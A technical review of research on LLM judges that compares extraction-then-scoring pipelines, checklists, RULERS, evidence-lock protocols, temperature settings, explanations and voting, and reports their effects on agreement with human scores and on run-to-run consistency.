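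A higher kappa didn't always mean more exact matches. On the essays, GPT-4o matched the human score 28.0% of the time when scoring directly and 26.9% of the time with AutoSCORE. Its kappa still rose because its average error shrank slightly and weighted kappa penalises large errors most.

Human annotators checked the forms for 258 science responses and found frequent extraction errors. The conclusion and the number of validity improvements were each correct 90% of the time, and the number of design improvements was correct 72% of the time. If these errors were independent, only 58% of the forms would have been right in all three fields. Some mistakes wouldn't affect the score, and the scoring call could correct others by rereading the response. Wang and colleagues didn't test a scoring call without access to the response, so we can't tell how much rereading helped.

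### Checklists in a single call

A checklist combines the evidence and the score, because each yes-or-no answer is a piece of evidence and the score is a count of the "yes" answers. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) starts with questions written by people, such as whether every word is spelled correctly. GPT-4o adds more specific questions and removes redundant or irrelevant ones. The judge then answers a batch of questions in one prompt, and the score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

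Across 12 judges, the average rank correlation with human ratings of news summaries was 0.48 with CheckEval and 0.40 with G-Eval's direct scores, and it was higher with CheckEval for every judge. Agreement between judges rose much more. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, rose from 0.09 to 0.48 across all 12 judges and from 0.05 to 0.67 among the three largest open models, but reached only 0.24 among the three smallest.

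Two judges can agree more easily on a yes or no than on one of five levels, so part of this gain may come from the format, although Lee and colleagues report that the format doesn't explain all of it. The gain is in agreement between judges. The experiments used temperature 0 and a fixed random seed, so they don't measure how much one judge's scores vary between runs.

Judges can also agree with one another and still be wrong. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, replaced free-form scores with a fixed checklist for each question, and the rank correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82. *OpenBioRQ* has not yet compared the scores with those of human experts. If a checklist omitted something important, every judge would miss it.

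*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025), an independent test, found smaller benefits. It tried six ways of generating checklists on eight judges. It also tested selective use, in which the judge first grades each case ten times without a checklist and applies one only if its verdicts vary. Selective use significantly improved judges' choices between two answers in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type, but it brought no significant improvement in scoring single answers.

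The benefit may be larger than measured, because the experts who scored the single answers agreed only moderately with one another. But the checklists were also imperfect. Furuhashi and colleagues looked at checklists that had moved one judge's scores away from the human scores, and found that deleting an item helped in about 40% of cases, usually by a small amount. Most of the items in these checklists looked reasonable to human readers, so a designer couldn't easily have spotted the harmful ones.

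### RULERS and checked quotations

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, add checked quotations and calibration to a checklist. Their system, RULERS, works in three stages:

1. A language model turns the human rubric into a checklist of 20 items, grouped into traits such as organisation and use of evidence. Software saves this version and uses it unchanged for every text.
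2. The judge reads the text, with its sentences numbered, and rates each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). It also copies out supporting quotations, and software checks that each one appears word for word in the sentence cited.
3. A regression, fitted on 200 texts that people have scored, converts the trait scores and a few other signals into a final score. A last adjustment makes the spread of scores match the human one.

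Suppose a trait has five items and the judge rates them 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The total is 6 out of a possible 10, so on a scale from 1 to 6 the trait score is 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4. The judge does not choose this number, and the final score comes from the regression, which does not take the text as input.

Locking the rubric reduces variance but may add bias, as does saving and reusing a model-written reference answer. Hong and colleagues converted each rubric three times. For summaries, the number of items that required quoting a sentence averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2, so the saved version depends heavily on chance.

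Checking a quotation can prove that the judge did not invent it, but not that it supports the rating or that the judge found the most important passage. Some criteria also have no obvious passage to quote. RULERS lets the judge cite a whole paragraph for organisation, and report low confidence when a criterion such as overall readability can't be tied to a passage.

Kumar and colleagues tested citations more directly by numbering the sentences of the source document and requiring the judge to cite one for every complaint. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. This is a useful reduction, but the judge still made most of the false complaints and attached citations to them.

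RULERS had the highest weighted kappa in 14 of 16 combinations of four datasets and four judges. Hong and colleagues then removed one part at a time, using GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| Version | Essays | Summaries | Learners' essays | Text written from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.708 | 0.398 | 0.529 | 0.614 |
| No locked rubric | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.506 | 0.548 |
| No quoted evidence | 0.683 | 0.374 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
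| No matching to the spread of human scores | 0.657 | 0.340 | 0.491 | 0.504 |

Removing the evidence lowered kappa on all four datasets, but always by less than removing either of the other parts did. The drops are also small compared with their uncertainty. On the essays, kappa fell by 0.024, and the standard error without evidence was 0.041. The full system's standard error was only 0.006, which suggests the reduced versions were tested on far fewer essays. If evidence made no difference, kappa would still fall on all four datasets by chance about one time in 16.

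The experiment removed the evidence but kept the checklist, so this result applies only to the quotations and the checking of them. It is weak evidence that they improve accuracy. They may still be useful because they let a person check a score quickly.

### An independent test of AutoSCORE

Hong and colleagues also ran AutoSCORE as a baseline on the same 16 combinations. It beat direct scoring in only four of them, one by just 0.007. On essays by people learning English, it did worse with every judge. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, kappa was 0.249 for direct scoring and 0.045 for AutoSCORE.

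AutoSCORE has the same result on summaries for both Llama models (0.0419), which may be an error in the table. Without those two results, AutoSCORE still wins only four of 14 comparisons. Its performance depends on how well someone converts each new rubric into a form, and Hong and colleagues had no particular reason to tune a competing method. But direct scoring got no special tuning either.

The two papers' results conflict even on similar tasks. When GPT-4o scored school essays from 1 to 6, Wang and colleagues found that AutoSCORE raised kappa from 0.251 to 0.344, whereas Hong and colleagues found that it lowered kappa from 0.443 to 0.391 on a newer set of essays. The gains in the original paper are real for the tasks tested there but don't carry over reliably to others.

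### Singh's evidence-lock experiment

The strongest evidence against separating the steps concerns two calls without source access. Singh took 500 comparisons from each of three datasets with known human preferences. HelpSteer3 has pairs of replies in a conversation, FeedbackQA has passages that people rated as answers to a question, and CoVal has responses that people ranked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judged all 1,500 pairs in both orders under four protocols, which makes 24,000 judgments:

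- Standard: the judge reads the question and both answers, explains its reasoning, and chooses A, B or a tie.
- Structured: the judge does the same in one call, but first lists criteria and exact evidence from both answers.
- Evidence lock: an extraction call lists the strengths, errors and evidence in both answers, with an instruction not to indicate which is better. A decision call then sees only this record.
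- Pointwise lock: two separate calls each assess one answer without seeing the other, and a decision call sees only the two assessments.

In this table, each cell gives the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then GPT-5. The token counts are for Claude only.

| Protocol | Agreement with human preferences | Order inconsistency | Calls | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.3%, 75.8% | 11%, 8% | 1 | 1,279 |
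| Structured | 76.0%, 75.6% | 9%, 8% | 1 | 1,864 |
| Evidence lock | 71.7%, 70.0% | 19%, 16% | 2 | 4,183 |
| Pointwise lock | 67.3%, 69.2% | 19%, 13% | 3 | 6,825 |

Compared with structured judging, the evidence lock lowered agreement by 4.3 points for Claude (95% interval 2.8 to 5.7) and 5.6 points for GPT-5 (4.2 to 7.0). It also raised order inconsistency by 9.5 and 8.0 points, respectively. Structured judging, which asks for evidence within a single call, was not clearly more or less accurate than standard judging, as the small differences between them could be due to chance.

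The evidence lock did worse than standard judging with both judges on all three datasets. The losses were smallest on HelpSteer3, at 2.4 and 4.2 points, and its answers were the longest. That fits the idea that extraction is more useful for long answers, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

Singh also had a model compare Claude's explanations with the reasons people had given for their preferences. The explanations included the deciding criterion 72.1% of the time under structured judging and 65.2% under the evidence lock. Unsupported claims stayed at around 2% in both. If these model-generated labels are right, the records omitted the deciding criterion far more often than they included unsupported claims.

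### What the experiment cannot isolate

The evidence lock adds a call, separates extraction from the decision, freezes the record, and hides the answers from the decision call. Singh acknowledges that the experiment can't show which of these changes causes the damage. The decision call also loses the question, so it may lack information about what the user wanted. To separate these effects, a researcher could give the same saved record to three decision calls: one with nothing else, one with the question, and one with the question and both answers. Singh sensibly recommends the last arrangement but didn't test it.

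Ties may account for some of the lost agreement. The judge could declare a tie, but the human label was always A or B, so every tie counted as wrong. A decision call working from a sparse record may have declared more ties.

Some of the rise in order inconsistency may be run-to-run variance, which the experiment didn't measure separately. Neither judge could run at temperature 0 with reasoning on, and using two calls in a row adds another source of randomness, because the extraction call may write a different record each time.

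### A record that leaves out the deciding detail

Suppose a user asks for a simple loaf for a friend who can't eat dairy. Answer A has clear steps, but the seventh is to brush the crust with melted butter. Answer B is shorter and vaguer, and contains no dairy. B should win. The extraction call produces this record:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Clear steps, with a kneading time and an oven temperature | Correct ingredients |
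| Errors | None found | No oven temperature |

The decision call receives only this record and chooses A. The only false statement in the record is "None found", and no quotation check can catch a missing entry. A decision call that also received the answers might detect the butter.

Even if the record mentions the butter, the verdict could still be wrong. The record might list "butter glaze for a softer crust" as a strength of A, and a decision call that isn't given the question can't detect the error. Including the question would fix this second failure. If the record omits the butter, the decision call needs the answers themselves.

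A form with a field for "contains dairy" would probably prevent both. AutoSCORE's forms work this way, because the rubric specifies what the extraction call should look for. But in an open-ended comparison, nobody knows in advance which detail will decide the result.

### Why the results conflict

The most obvious difference between Singh's evidence lock and AutoSCORE is that the evidence lock's scoring step can't read the answers. This probably explains some of the harm, but it can't explain all of it. Hong and colleagues report that they followed AutoSCORE's original procedure, in which the scoring call can read the answer, and it still did worse than direct scoring in 12 of 16 cases. RULERS and CheckEval also do well even though their final step can't read the text.

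Which step makes the judgment may matter more. In RULERS and CheckEval, the judge rates each item while reading the text, and the final step only does arithmetic. In Singh's design, the extraction call reads the answers but is not allowed to say which is better, and the decision call must choose without reading them. The theoretical limit on a record made only from the answer applies to all three designs, but a record of ratings can preserve a judgment that a list of observations leaves out.

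Another possible explanation is that extraction suits criteria that can be listed in advance but not overall preferences. The dairy example makes this plausible, and the explanation fits the contrast between AutoSCORE's gains on school marking and Singh's losses on human preferences. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) uses a list to catch omissions from AI-written clinical notes. An extraction call, which isn't given the note, lists the facts in the consultation transcript, and the judge then checks whether the note contains each one. The list gives the judge information that the note may lack, much as Zhang's judges found incomplete answers by working through the reference.

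Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern with a much simpler checker, a small entailment model that only tests whether a statement follows from a text. After they linked each claim in an answer to evidence in the source, the model detected 92.7% of errors, compared with 91.5% for the LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase their sources, its balanced accuracy was 0.522, barely better than guessing. The final step after extraction can therefore be very simple when claims match the evidence almost literally.

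But listable criteria don't guarantee a gain. AutoSCORE's biology task only requires counting, and two of the three judges got worse at it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy to benefit and that extraction mistakes carried over. The task can't have been too easy for Llama 3.1 8B, which had a kappa of only 0.087 to begin with. Chen and colleagues cite work in which detailed rubrics helped judges on reasoning tasks but hurt them on coding tasks when some criteria were irrelevant.

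Judge strength is a weaker explanation. On the essays, AutoSCORE raised kappa by 0.058 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.093 for GPT-4o and 0.147 for Llama 3.1 70B. Wang and colleagues emphasise that it helps small models most, but they measure the gain as a percentage of a low starting score. In Hong and colleagues' tests, AutoSCORE helped the 8B model on one dataset and hurt it on three. Furuhashi and colleagues found that checklists improved small judges only slightly in pairwise comparisons.

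Whether a judge reasons at length before answering may matter more than its size. Both of Singh's judges do, but none of those in the AutoSCORE and RULERS experiments does. A reasoning judge may already gather evidence in its reasoning, which would explain why asking Singh's judges to include it in their output changed so little. This is a guess, because no experiment here tests the same design on both kinds of judge.

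Calibration explains part of RULERS's advantage. These are the results on the argumentative essays with GPT-4o mini, before and after Hong and colleagues fitted each method's scores to the same human scale:

| Method | Tokens per essay | Kappa before calibration | Kappa after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 1,421 | 0.458 | 0.541 |
| CheckEval | 1,255 | 0.463 | 0.546 |
| AutoSCORE | 3,720 | 0.465 | 0.470 |
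| RULERS | 4,812 | not reported | 0.708 |

Calibration alone closed a third of the gap between direct scoring and RULERS on these essays, and just over half of it on summaries and on text written from data. It did little for AutoSCORE, which suggests that AutoSCORE's problem was not a strict or lenient scale, since calibration could have corrected that.

Essay length, rather than the evidence or the checklist, could account for part of the remaining gap. In a worked example on one essay, RULERS's regression also used the essay's length, while calibrated direct scoring used only the judge's score. Length could help RULERS because human markers often give longer essays higher marks. Adding length to the calibration of direct scoring would test this.

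### The cost in calls and tokens

Separate steps use more tokens because each call reads or writes more text. On the argumentative essays, AutoSCORE used 2.6 times as many tokens as direct scoring, and RULERS used 3.4 times as many. RULERS still used fewer tokens than a method that scored each trait in its own call, which used 5,774 per essay. CheckEval cost slightly less than direct scoring because it puts many questions into one prompt. Lee and colleagues used it to grade 1,600 summaries for about $22 with GPT-4o and $1.30 with GPT-4o mini.

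A fair test would give the simpler method the same amount of compute. AutoSCORE uses enough to grade each essay directly twice, with some left over. In Singh's experiment, Claude wrote 4,183 tokens for one evidence-lock verdict, while two structured verdicts would have taken 3,728. A developer could use those two verdicts to judge the pair once in each order, which would show whether the verdict changes with the order and still let the judge see both answers together. Developers who need a record for auditing can save the evidence from the structured call, without any loss of agreement in Singh's data.

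## Experiments that change temperature and sampling

Lowering a judge's temperature is the easiest of the three designs to try because it needs no new prompt or extra call. Li and colleagues, who argued from the softmax formula that temperature mainly affects scatter, also tested this claim. They used 350 questions from MT-Bench, which have human verdicts, and 150 from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Each question came with answers from two models. The judge either picked the better answer, picked it with the help of a reference answer, or scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. For each format, one prompt asked only for the verdict and another also asked for a brief explanation. They ran each prompt at six temperatures from 0.01 to 3.0 with ten random seeds, which took 180,000 calls for each of the two main judges, Qwen3-Next 80B and Gemma 3 27B.

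### Consistency falls faster than accuracy

Each cell below gives the MT-Bench results at temperatures 0.01, 1.0 and 3.0, averaged over the three formats. Consistency is the share of consecutive runs that gave the same verdict.

| Judge and prompt | Agreement with humans | Consistency | Unreadable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, verdict only | 58%, 57%, 55% | 96%, 91%, 77% | 0%, 0%, 7% |
| Qwen, with explanation | 57%, 56%, 49% | 92%, 85%, 61% | 3%, 5%, 29% |
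| Gemma, verdict only | 56%, 55%, 54% | 99%, 95%, 85% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Gemma, with explanation | 54%, 54%, 52% | 96%, 89%, 74% | 0%, 0%, 6% |

When temperature rose from 0.01 to 1.0, consistency fell by 5 to 7 points and agreement fell by no more than 1. At 3.0, a setting few developers would choose, consistency was 14 to 30 points lower than at 0.01, and agreement was 1 to 8 points lower.

Many of a judge's verdicts can change without much effect on its accuracy. Suppose a judge matches the human label on 57 of 100 pairs, and a higher temperature changes 12 of its verdicts at random. About seven of those were right and become wrong. The other five were wrong, and about half of them become right, because the possible verdicts are A, B or a tie, so a wrong verdict can change to only two others, one of which is right. The net loss is about four matches. The actual loss should be smaller, since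 the verdicts most likely to change are close calls, which the judge was more likely to get wrong.

Li and colleagues also added a third judge, Qwen3 30B, and compared all runs at temperature 1.5 or above with all runs below it. Without explanations, the higher temperatures lowered consistency by 13 points and agreement by 0.6 points, though the drop in agreement could be chance. With explanations, they lowered consistency by 14 points and agreement by 2.9 points.

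The MMLU-Pro results look similar, with average agreement of 62%, 61% and 56% at the three temperatures, but they are weaker evidence. GPT-5.4 supplied the labels, and its prompt included the correct option, which should have helped, but also named the model that wrote each answer. The labels may therefore have the name bias that blinding is meant to prevent.

Li and colleagues also fixed top-p at 0.95, which probably made the judges look steadier at ordinary temperatures. With this setting, the judge samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens that together make up at least 95% of the probability. Suppose a judge gives 98% to "B" and 1% each to "A" and a tie. At temperature 1, top-p removes the two unlikely verdicts and the judge always writes "B". At temperature 3, the probabilities become 70%, 15% and 15%, so top-p removes none of the verdicts and the judge would choose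 something other than "B" in 30% of runs.

At high temperatures, a judge's verdict can contradict its explanation. In one of the paper's examples, two models both miscalculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice. At temperature 3.0, the judge concludes in its printed explanation that the second answer is preferable, but Li and colleagues report its verdict as a tie.

### Verdicts that software cannot read

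High temperatures also made judges break the required output format, JSON, a text format that software can parse. The effect was strongest when Qwen compared MMLU-Pro answers with a reference and had to explain its verdict. In that setup, the share of unparseable output rose from 11% at temperature 0.01 to 49% at 3.0.

A low temperature did not always prevent unreadable output. When Qwen explained its choice between two MMLU-Pro answers without a reference, 25% of its outputs were already unreadable at a temperature of 0.01, compared with none when it gave no explanation. The cause is probably formatting more than sampling, because the explanation has to fit inside the JSON, and a stray quotation mark or some mathematical notation can break it. Gemma wrote explanations for the same questions and produced almost no unreadable output at 0.01 or 1.0.

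These failures make the agreement figures at high temperatures hard to interpret. The paper's formula counts an unreadable verdict as a disagreement. If the published figures follow that formula, Qwen's readable verdicts on MT-Bench pairs matched the human label 61% of the time at temperature 0.01 and 84% at 3.0 when it explained its choices. Random noise is unlikely to improve a judge that much. Either Qwen's output failed mostly on the hard pairs, or the published averages leave out some of the failures. The problem hardly affects the verdict-only results up to temperature 1.0, where nearly all output was readable.

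Excluding the failures, as Inspect does, would leave only about three quarters of Qwen's explained choices between MMLU-Pro answers, and those may not be typical. Li and colleagues suggest having a second, low-temperature model repair the output, but did not test this. Asking again after a failure would be simpler but would require extra model calls.

### Smaller sweeps on other tasks

Five other studies varied temperature over the range that developers normally use. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two judges score 150 items from six benchmarks and compared their scores with the average score from 12 human raters. The table gives the absolute-agreement ICC at each temperature.

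| Judge and scale | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, 0–5 | 0.760 | 0.765 | 0.741 | 0.744 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 0–10 | 0.753 | 0.694 | 0.712 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 0–100 | 0.747 | 0.738 | 0.747 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0–5 | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.788 | 0.782 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0–10 | 0.765 | 0.779 | 0.764 | 0.749 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0–100 | 0.766 | 0.768 | 0.704 | 0.784 |

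On the 0–5 scale, both judges agreed slightly better with people at the two lower temperatures. The other rows show no steady trend. The largest change, Gemini's rise from 0.704 to 0.784 at a higher temperature, is probably noise. It is also larger than most of the differences between scales, so the paper's conclusion that the 0–5 scale gives the best agreement at every temperature is less secure than its main results.

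*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured order inconsistency at different temperatures. Its test suite, SAGE, has six answers to each of 650 questions, and the judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders. Models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard set. On the hard set, the order inconsistency of Qwen3 4B was 38% at each of five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and that of Qwen3 30B stayed between 40% and 42%.

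If sampling noise had caused most of these reversals, they should have become more common as the temperature rose. They didn't, so the cause is more likely to be position bias, with these judges seeming to choose by position when two answers are close. Lowering the temperature would not have reduced the reversals. Nor would it have reduced contradictions within a ranking, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. At every temperature, removing all the contradictions on the hard set would have meant changing about six of Qwen3 4B's 30 verdicts per question.

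In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), three judges, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, scored texts by 32 models on 100 writing tasks at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. The study had no human scores, so it measures only how well the judges agreed with one another. Song and colleagues describe this agreement as remarkably stable across temperatures. But for texts by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B, two of the strongest models, the average correlation between judges fell from 0.70 at temperature 0 to 0.66 at 0.3 and 0.52 at 1.0.

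If the higher temperature only added independent noise to every judge's scores, a fall from 0.70 to 0.52 would mean that the variance of each judge's scores rose by about 35%. That is a large increase for individual texts, but the noise almost disappears from the average over 100 tasks, as the formula for a benchmark average predicts. The judges ranked the 32 models in nearly the same order at every temperature, with an average rank correlation of 0.986. Developers can therefore largely ignore temperature in this range if they need only a leaderboard, but not if they use each score separately, for example as a training reward.

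### Temperature compared with other choices

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of temperature with the effects of other settings. The judges graded plans in which a model calls a series of software tools to carry out a request. Each judge gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for the choice of tools, the inputs to each tool, the order of the calls and the coverage of the request. A program scored the same plans against a known correct sequence. Alignment is 100% minus the average difference between the judge's scores and the program's.

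Changing Qwen3 32B's temperature between 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 changed its alignment by at most 0.6 points at any difficulty level. For GPT-OSS 120B, judging a different model's plans, the largest change was 0.25 points. Replacing a free-form prompt with one that set out the criteria separately had a larger effect, raising Qwen3's alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points when it was given the correct sequence.

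The structured prompt's advantage did not fully carry over to a second pairing, in which QwQ 32B judged plans by SmolLM3 3B. The prompt gained 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones but lost 0.8 on hard ones. Showing judges the correct sequence raised alignment for QwQ 32B and GPT-OSS 120B but lowered it by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 for GPT-5.4. In most cases, these choices mattered more than temperature.

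The small temperature effect is an average over thousands of plans, so many individual verdicts could still have changed in ways that cancelled out. The program's scores are also an imperfect standard. In one plan, a model made two independent calls in the reverse of the expected order and then combined their results. The program scored the order 0.33 and the judge scored it 1, which seems more sensible. A human annotator who checked 480 of the program's scores agreed with 92.7% of them.

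### Commercial models at temperatures 0 and 1

Lowering the temperature doesn't make every judge's scores more consistent. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five commercial models score answers from a company's chatbot from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness. Each model scored every answer ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 almost eliminated the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and clearly reduced it for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved only slightly, and Haiku's completeness scores varied more at 0 than at 1. With only ten runs per answer, that small increase could be chance, but the lack of any real improvement is harder to explain that way. Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output, partly because of how providers run their models. Mean scores stayed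 about the same for all five models.

At temperature 1, Gemini scored a few answers 1 for accuracy in some runs and 0 in others. At temperature 0, it gave each of these answers the same score in every run. A company that used these scores to decide which customer questions need a human would then treat each question consistently, but it could no longer identify close decisions by repeating the grading.

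### What written explanations do to the scatter

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, both judges were less consistent with explanations than without them at all three temperatures in the table, probably because writing an explanation means sampling more tokens. Explanations also rarely improved accuracy. At temperature 0.01, they lowered agreement with the labels in eight of the 12 combinations of judge, format and dataset, left it unchanged in three and raised it in one. Unreadable output accounts for some of Qwen's losses, but Gemma's output was readable.

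This seems to conflict with the result from Wang, Zhang and Choi that an explanation sharply narrows a judge's score distribution. But that distribution describes only what the judge might write after one particular explanation. Across repeated runs,

variance of the score = average variance after one explanation + variance between explanations

Writing an explanation before scoring can reduce the variance of the score given that explanation almost to zero, while increasing the variance between explanations. Suppose a judge writes a critical explanation in half of its runs and then always scores the answer 2, and writes a favourable one in the other half and then always scores it 4. In any single run, the judge assigns all the token probability to one score, but across runs the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point.

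Whether explanations make a judge steadier also depends on the model. Feng and colleagues removed them from the prompts of 13 judges. On SAGE's easy set, order inconsistency rose for ten judges and fell for three. On the hard set, it rose for seven and fell for six. The largest changes on the hard set were a rise from 41% to 65% for Qwen3 30B and a fall from 47% to 35% for DeepSeek-V3.

Some of these judges reason before they produce any visible output, so removing the explanation doesn't stop them from reasoning. GPT-OSS 120B became more consistent when Feng and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from low to high. But when Verma and colleagues switched QwQ 32B's reasoning on and off in 24 conditions, its alignment never changed by more than 0.3 points. The results may differ because checking a plan against a list of criteria requires less reasoning than choosing between two good answers.

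### Voting, averaging and token probabilities

A developer can also keep the temperature moderate, sample several verdicts and combine them. Li and colleagues recommend a majority vote over several high-temperature samples but didn't test one. For a judge that writes only a verdict, voting should add almost nothing, because a vote over many samples gives the same verdict as a single low-temperature call.

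If the judge writes an explanation before its verdict, a vote over several runs can give a different result from a low-temperature call. When Qwen explained its MT-Bench verdicts at temperature 1.0, consecutive runs disagreed about 15% of the time, so a single run differs from the judge's most common verdict between 7% and 15% of the time. A vote can change only those verdicts, and it will replace some correct verdicts with wrong ones. The gain in accuracy is therefore likely to be a few points at most.

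For numerical scores, averaging works better than a majority vote because it can separate answers that the vote would leave tied. Such ties account for much of the advantage that Wang, Zhang and Choi found for the mean over the most likely score.

Average scores become misleading when the temperature is very high. Suppose a judge using a five-point scale gives 96% probability to a score of 5 and 1% to each lower score. The mean is 4.9 at temperature 1 but only 3.8 at temperature 3, because the higher temperature makes the unlikely scores more common. The most likely score is 5 at both temperatures. Averaging samples taken at a high temperature would pull the scores of good answers towards the middle of the scale, and taking more samples would not correct this.

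Averaging scores from different judges can remove errors that averaging repeated calls to one judge can't. Li, Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores of six models and compared the result with the average human score. On the 0–5 scale, the panel's ICC was 0.853, against 0.816 for the best single judge, GPT-4o, and 0.596 for the worst, Mistral 7B. The panel also beat its best member on the other two scales.

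But a panel doesn't help when its members make the same mistakes. On hard requests in AgentJudgeBench, when the prompt didn't include the correct sequence, the average of six judges had an alignment of 79.5%, and the best single judge had 79.8%. The panel also did no better than its best member when the prompt included the correct sequence.

### Getting more from the same number of calls

None of these experiments compares greedy decoding, voting, averaging and probability weighting using the same amount of compute, but the methods' compute needs differ enough for a rough comparison. When a provider returns token probabilities, a judge that gives a score without an explanation needs only one call for a probability-weighted score. G-Eval estimated the same kind of score from 20 samples. If the sampled scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, that estimate still has a standard error of 0.13.

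SAGE allows a rough comparison between using a panel and improving the prompt. Feng and colleagues combined the verdicts of three weaker models, which takes three times as many calls as using one. The panel had an order inconsistency of 11.6% on the easy set and 40.0% on the hard set, compared with 13.3% and 41.5% for the best of the three models alone. In a separate test, a judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair of answers. This reduced order inconsistency by 16.1% in relative terms and took 31 calls per question instead of 30.

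The two tests used different judges, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable, but the rubric was far cheaper. Feng and colleagues think the rubric works because a judge's criteria otherwise change from one pair of answers to the next. Like any saved rubric, though, it may add some bias while improving consistency.

In most of the tests by Feng and colleagues, judges were less consistent with ChatEval, a method in which several copies of a model debate the answers before judging. On the hard set, Qwen3 30B had an order inconsistency of 52% with debate and 41% with an ordinary explanation and no debate. Debate appeared to help this judge because the 52% was compared with 65%, which matches the judge's result without an explanation.

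In pairwise grading, a developer who can make a second call should probably use it to judge the same two answers in the opposite order. In a test with 800 pairs and 20 verdicts on each, Feng and colleagues estimated that a verdict matches the judge's most common one at least 97% of the time. Two calls in the same order would therefore disagree at most about 6% of the time, so the second would seldom add information. When Qwen3 4B judged the hard pairs in both orders, its verdicts conflicted 38% of the time. A conflict shows that the judge has no stable preference between the two answers, and the developer can record a tie or send the pair to a person.

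## How much scores vary when the same answers are graded again

The most direct way to measure a judge's run-to-run variance is to have it grade the same answers many times. Yagubyan did this with 29 questions in ten categories, including coding, writing, maths and ethics. Each question had one answer from GPT-4o mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1, with the answers in shuffled order. They could declare a tie. They also scored each answer separately 50 times, from 1 to 10.

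Yagubyan made the test hard on purpose by choosing answers of similar quality. The judges' scores averaged 9.3 for one set and 9.4 for the other. A benchmark that compares strong systems with weak ones would probably produce fewer flips.

### Where the flips happened

The mean flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, or 13.6% overall. The medians were only 4% and 6%, because 15 of the 29 questions produced about 90% of the flips. The two judges' flip rates averaged 23.6% on those 15 questions and 2.9% on the other 14.

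The two judges were unstable on mostly different questions. Each had eight questions with a flip rate above 20%, but only two questions were on both lists. On one maths question, GPT-4o mini had a flip rate of 46%, while GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict all 50 times. A developer therefore can't assume that a list of unstable questions found with one judge applies to another. Coding, writing and reasoning looked less stable than knowledge and role-play, but each category had only two to four questions, so the differences could be due to chance.

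Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers, so some of the flips may come from position bias rather than random sampling. The 13.6% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of run noise on these pairs. The paper also uses "A" for both GPT-4o mini's answer and the answer shown first, so its finding that GPT-4o mini favoured A on 72% of questions could reflect position bias or self-preference.

Yagubyan calculates that a 100-question benchmark would contain about 14 incorrect outcomes per run, enough to reverse close rankings. The study has no human labels, so "incorrect" means different from the judge's own majority verdict. Some flips favour one system and some the other, so they partly cancel. With GPT-4o mini's flip rates, the number of wins over 100 such questions would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 3. If each run also used new questions, the standard deviation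 would rise to about 5 for two evenly matched systems.

### What temperature 0 removed

Lowering the temperature to 0 cut GPT-4o mini's mean flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%. GPT-4.1 mini's rate fell less, from 13.9% to 7.9%, and seven of its 29 questions still had some flips.

Yagubyan ran only 10 trials per question at temperature 0, which makes flip rates look slightly lower. A judge that chose at random between two answers would have an average flip rate of 0.44 over 50 trials and 0.38 over 10. This difference is far too small to explain the reductions.

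The paper attributes the remaining flips to the way the provider runs its models, but answer order could also cause them. If Yagubyan shuffled the order in this test too, a judge that always gave the same output for the same prompt would still flip on any pair where its verdict depended on the order. That would produce a flip rate of 50%, which one question had at temperature 0. Repeating the test with the order fixed would separate the two explanations.

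### How many votes settle a verdict

Yagubyan drew random subsets of the 50 trials to see how often a vote among fewer trials gives the same verdict as all 50. A single trial matched the 50-trial verdict 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took three trials on average, and reaching 95% took 11. On the 14 stable questions, three trials were enough for 95%. On the other 15 questions, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and 50 trials did not reach 95%.

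The number of votes rises steeply as a judge gets closer to undecided. For a judge with two possible verdicts, binomial arithmetic gives the number of votes needed for a 95% chance of finding the verdict it gives more often:

| Flip rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 7 |
| 0.30 | about 15 |
| 0.40 | about 65 |
| 0.46 | about 420 |

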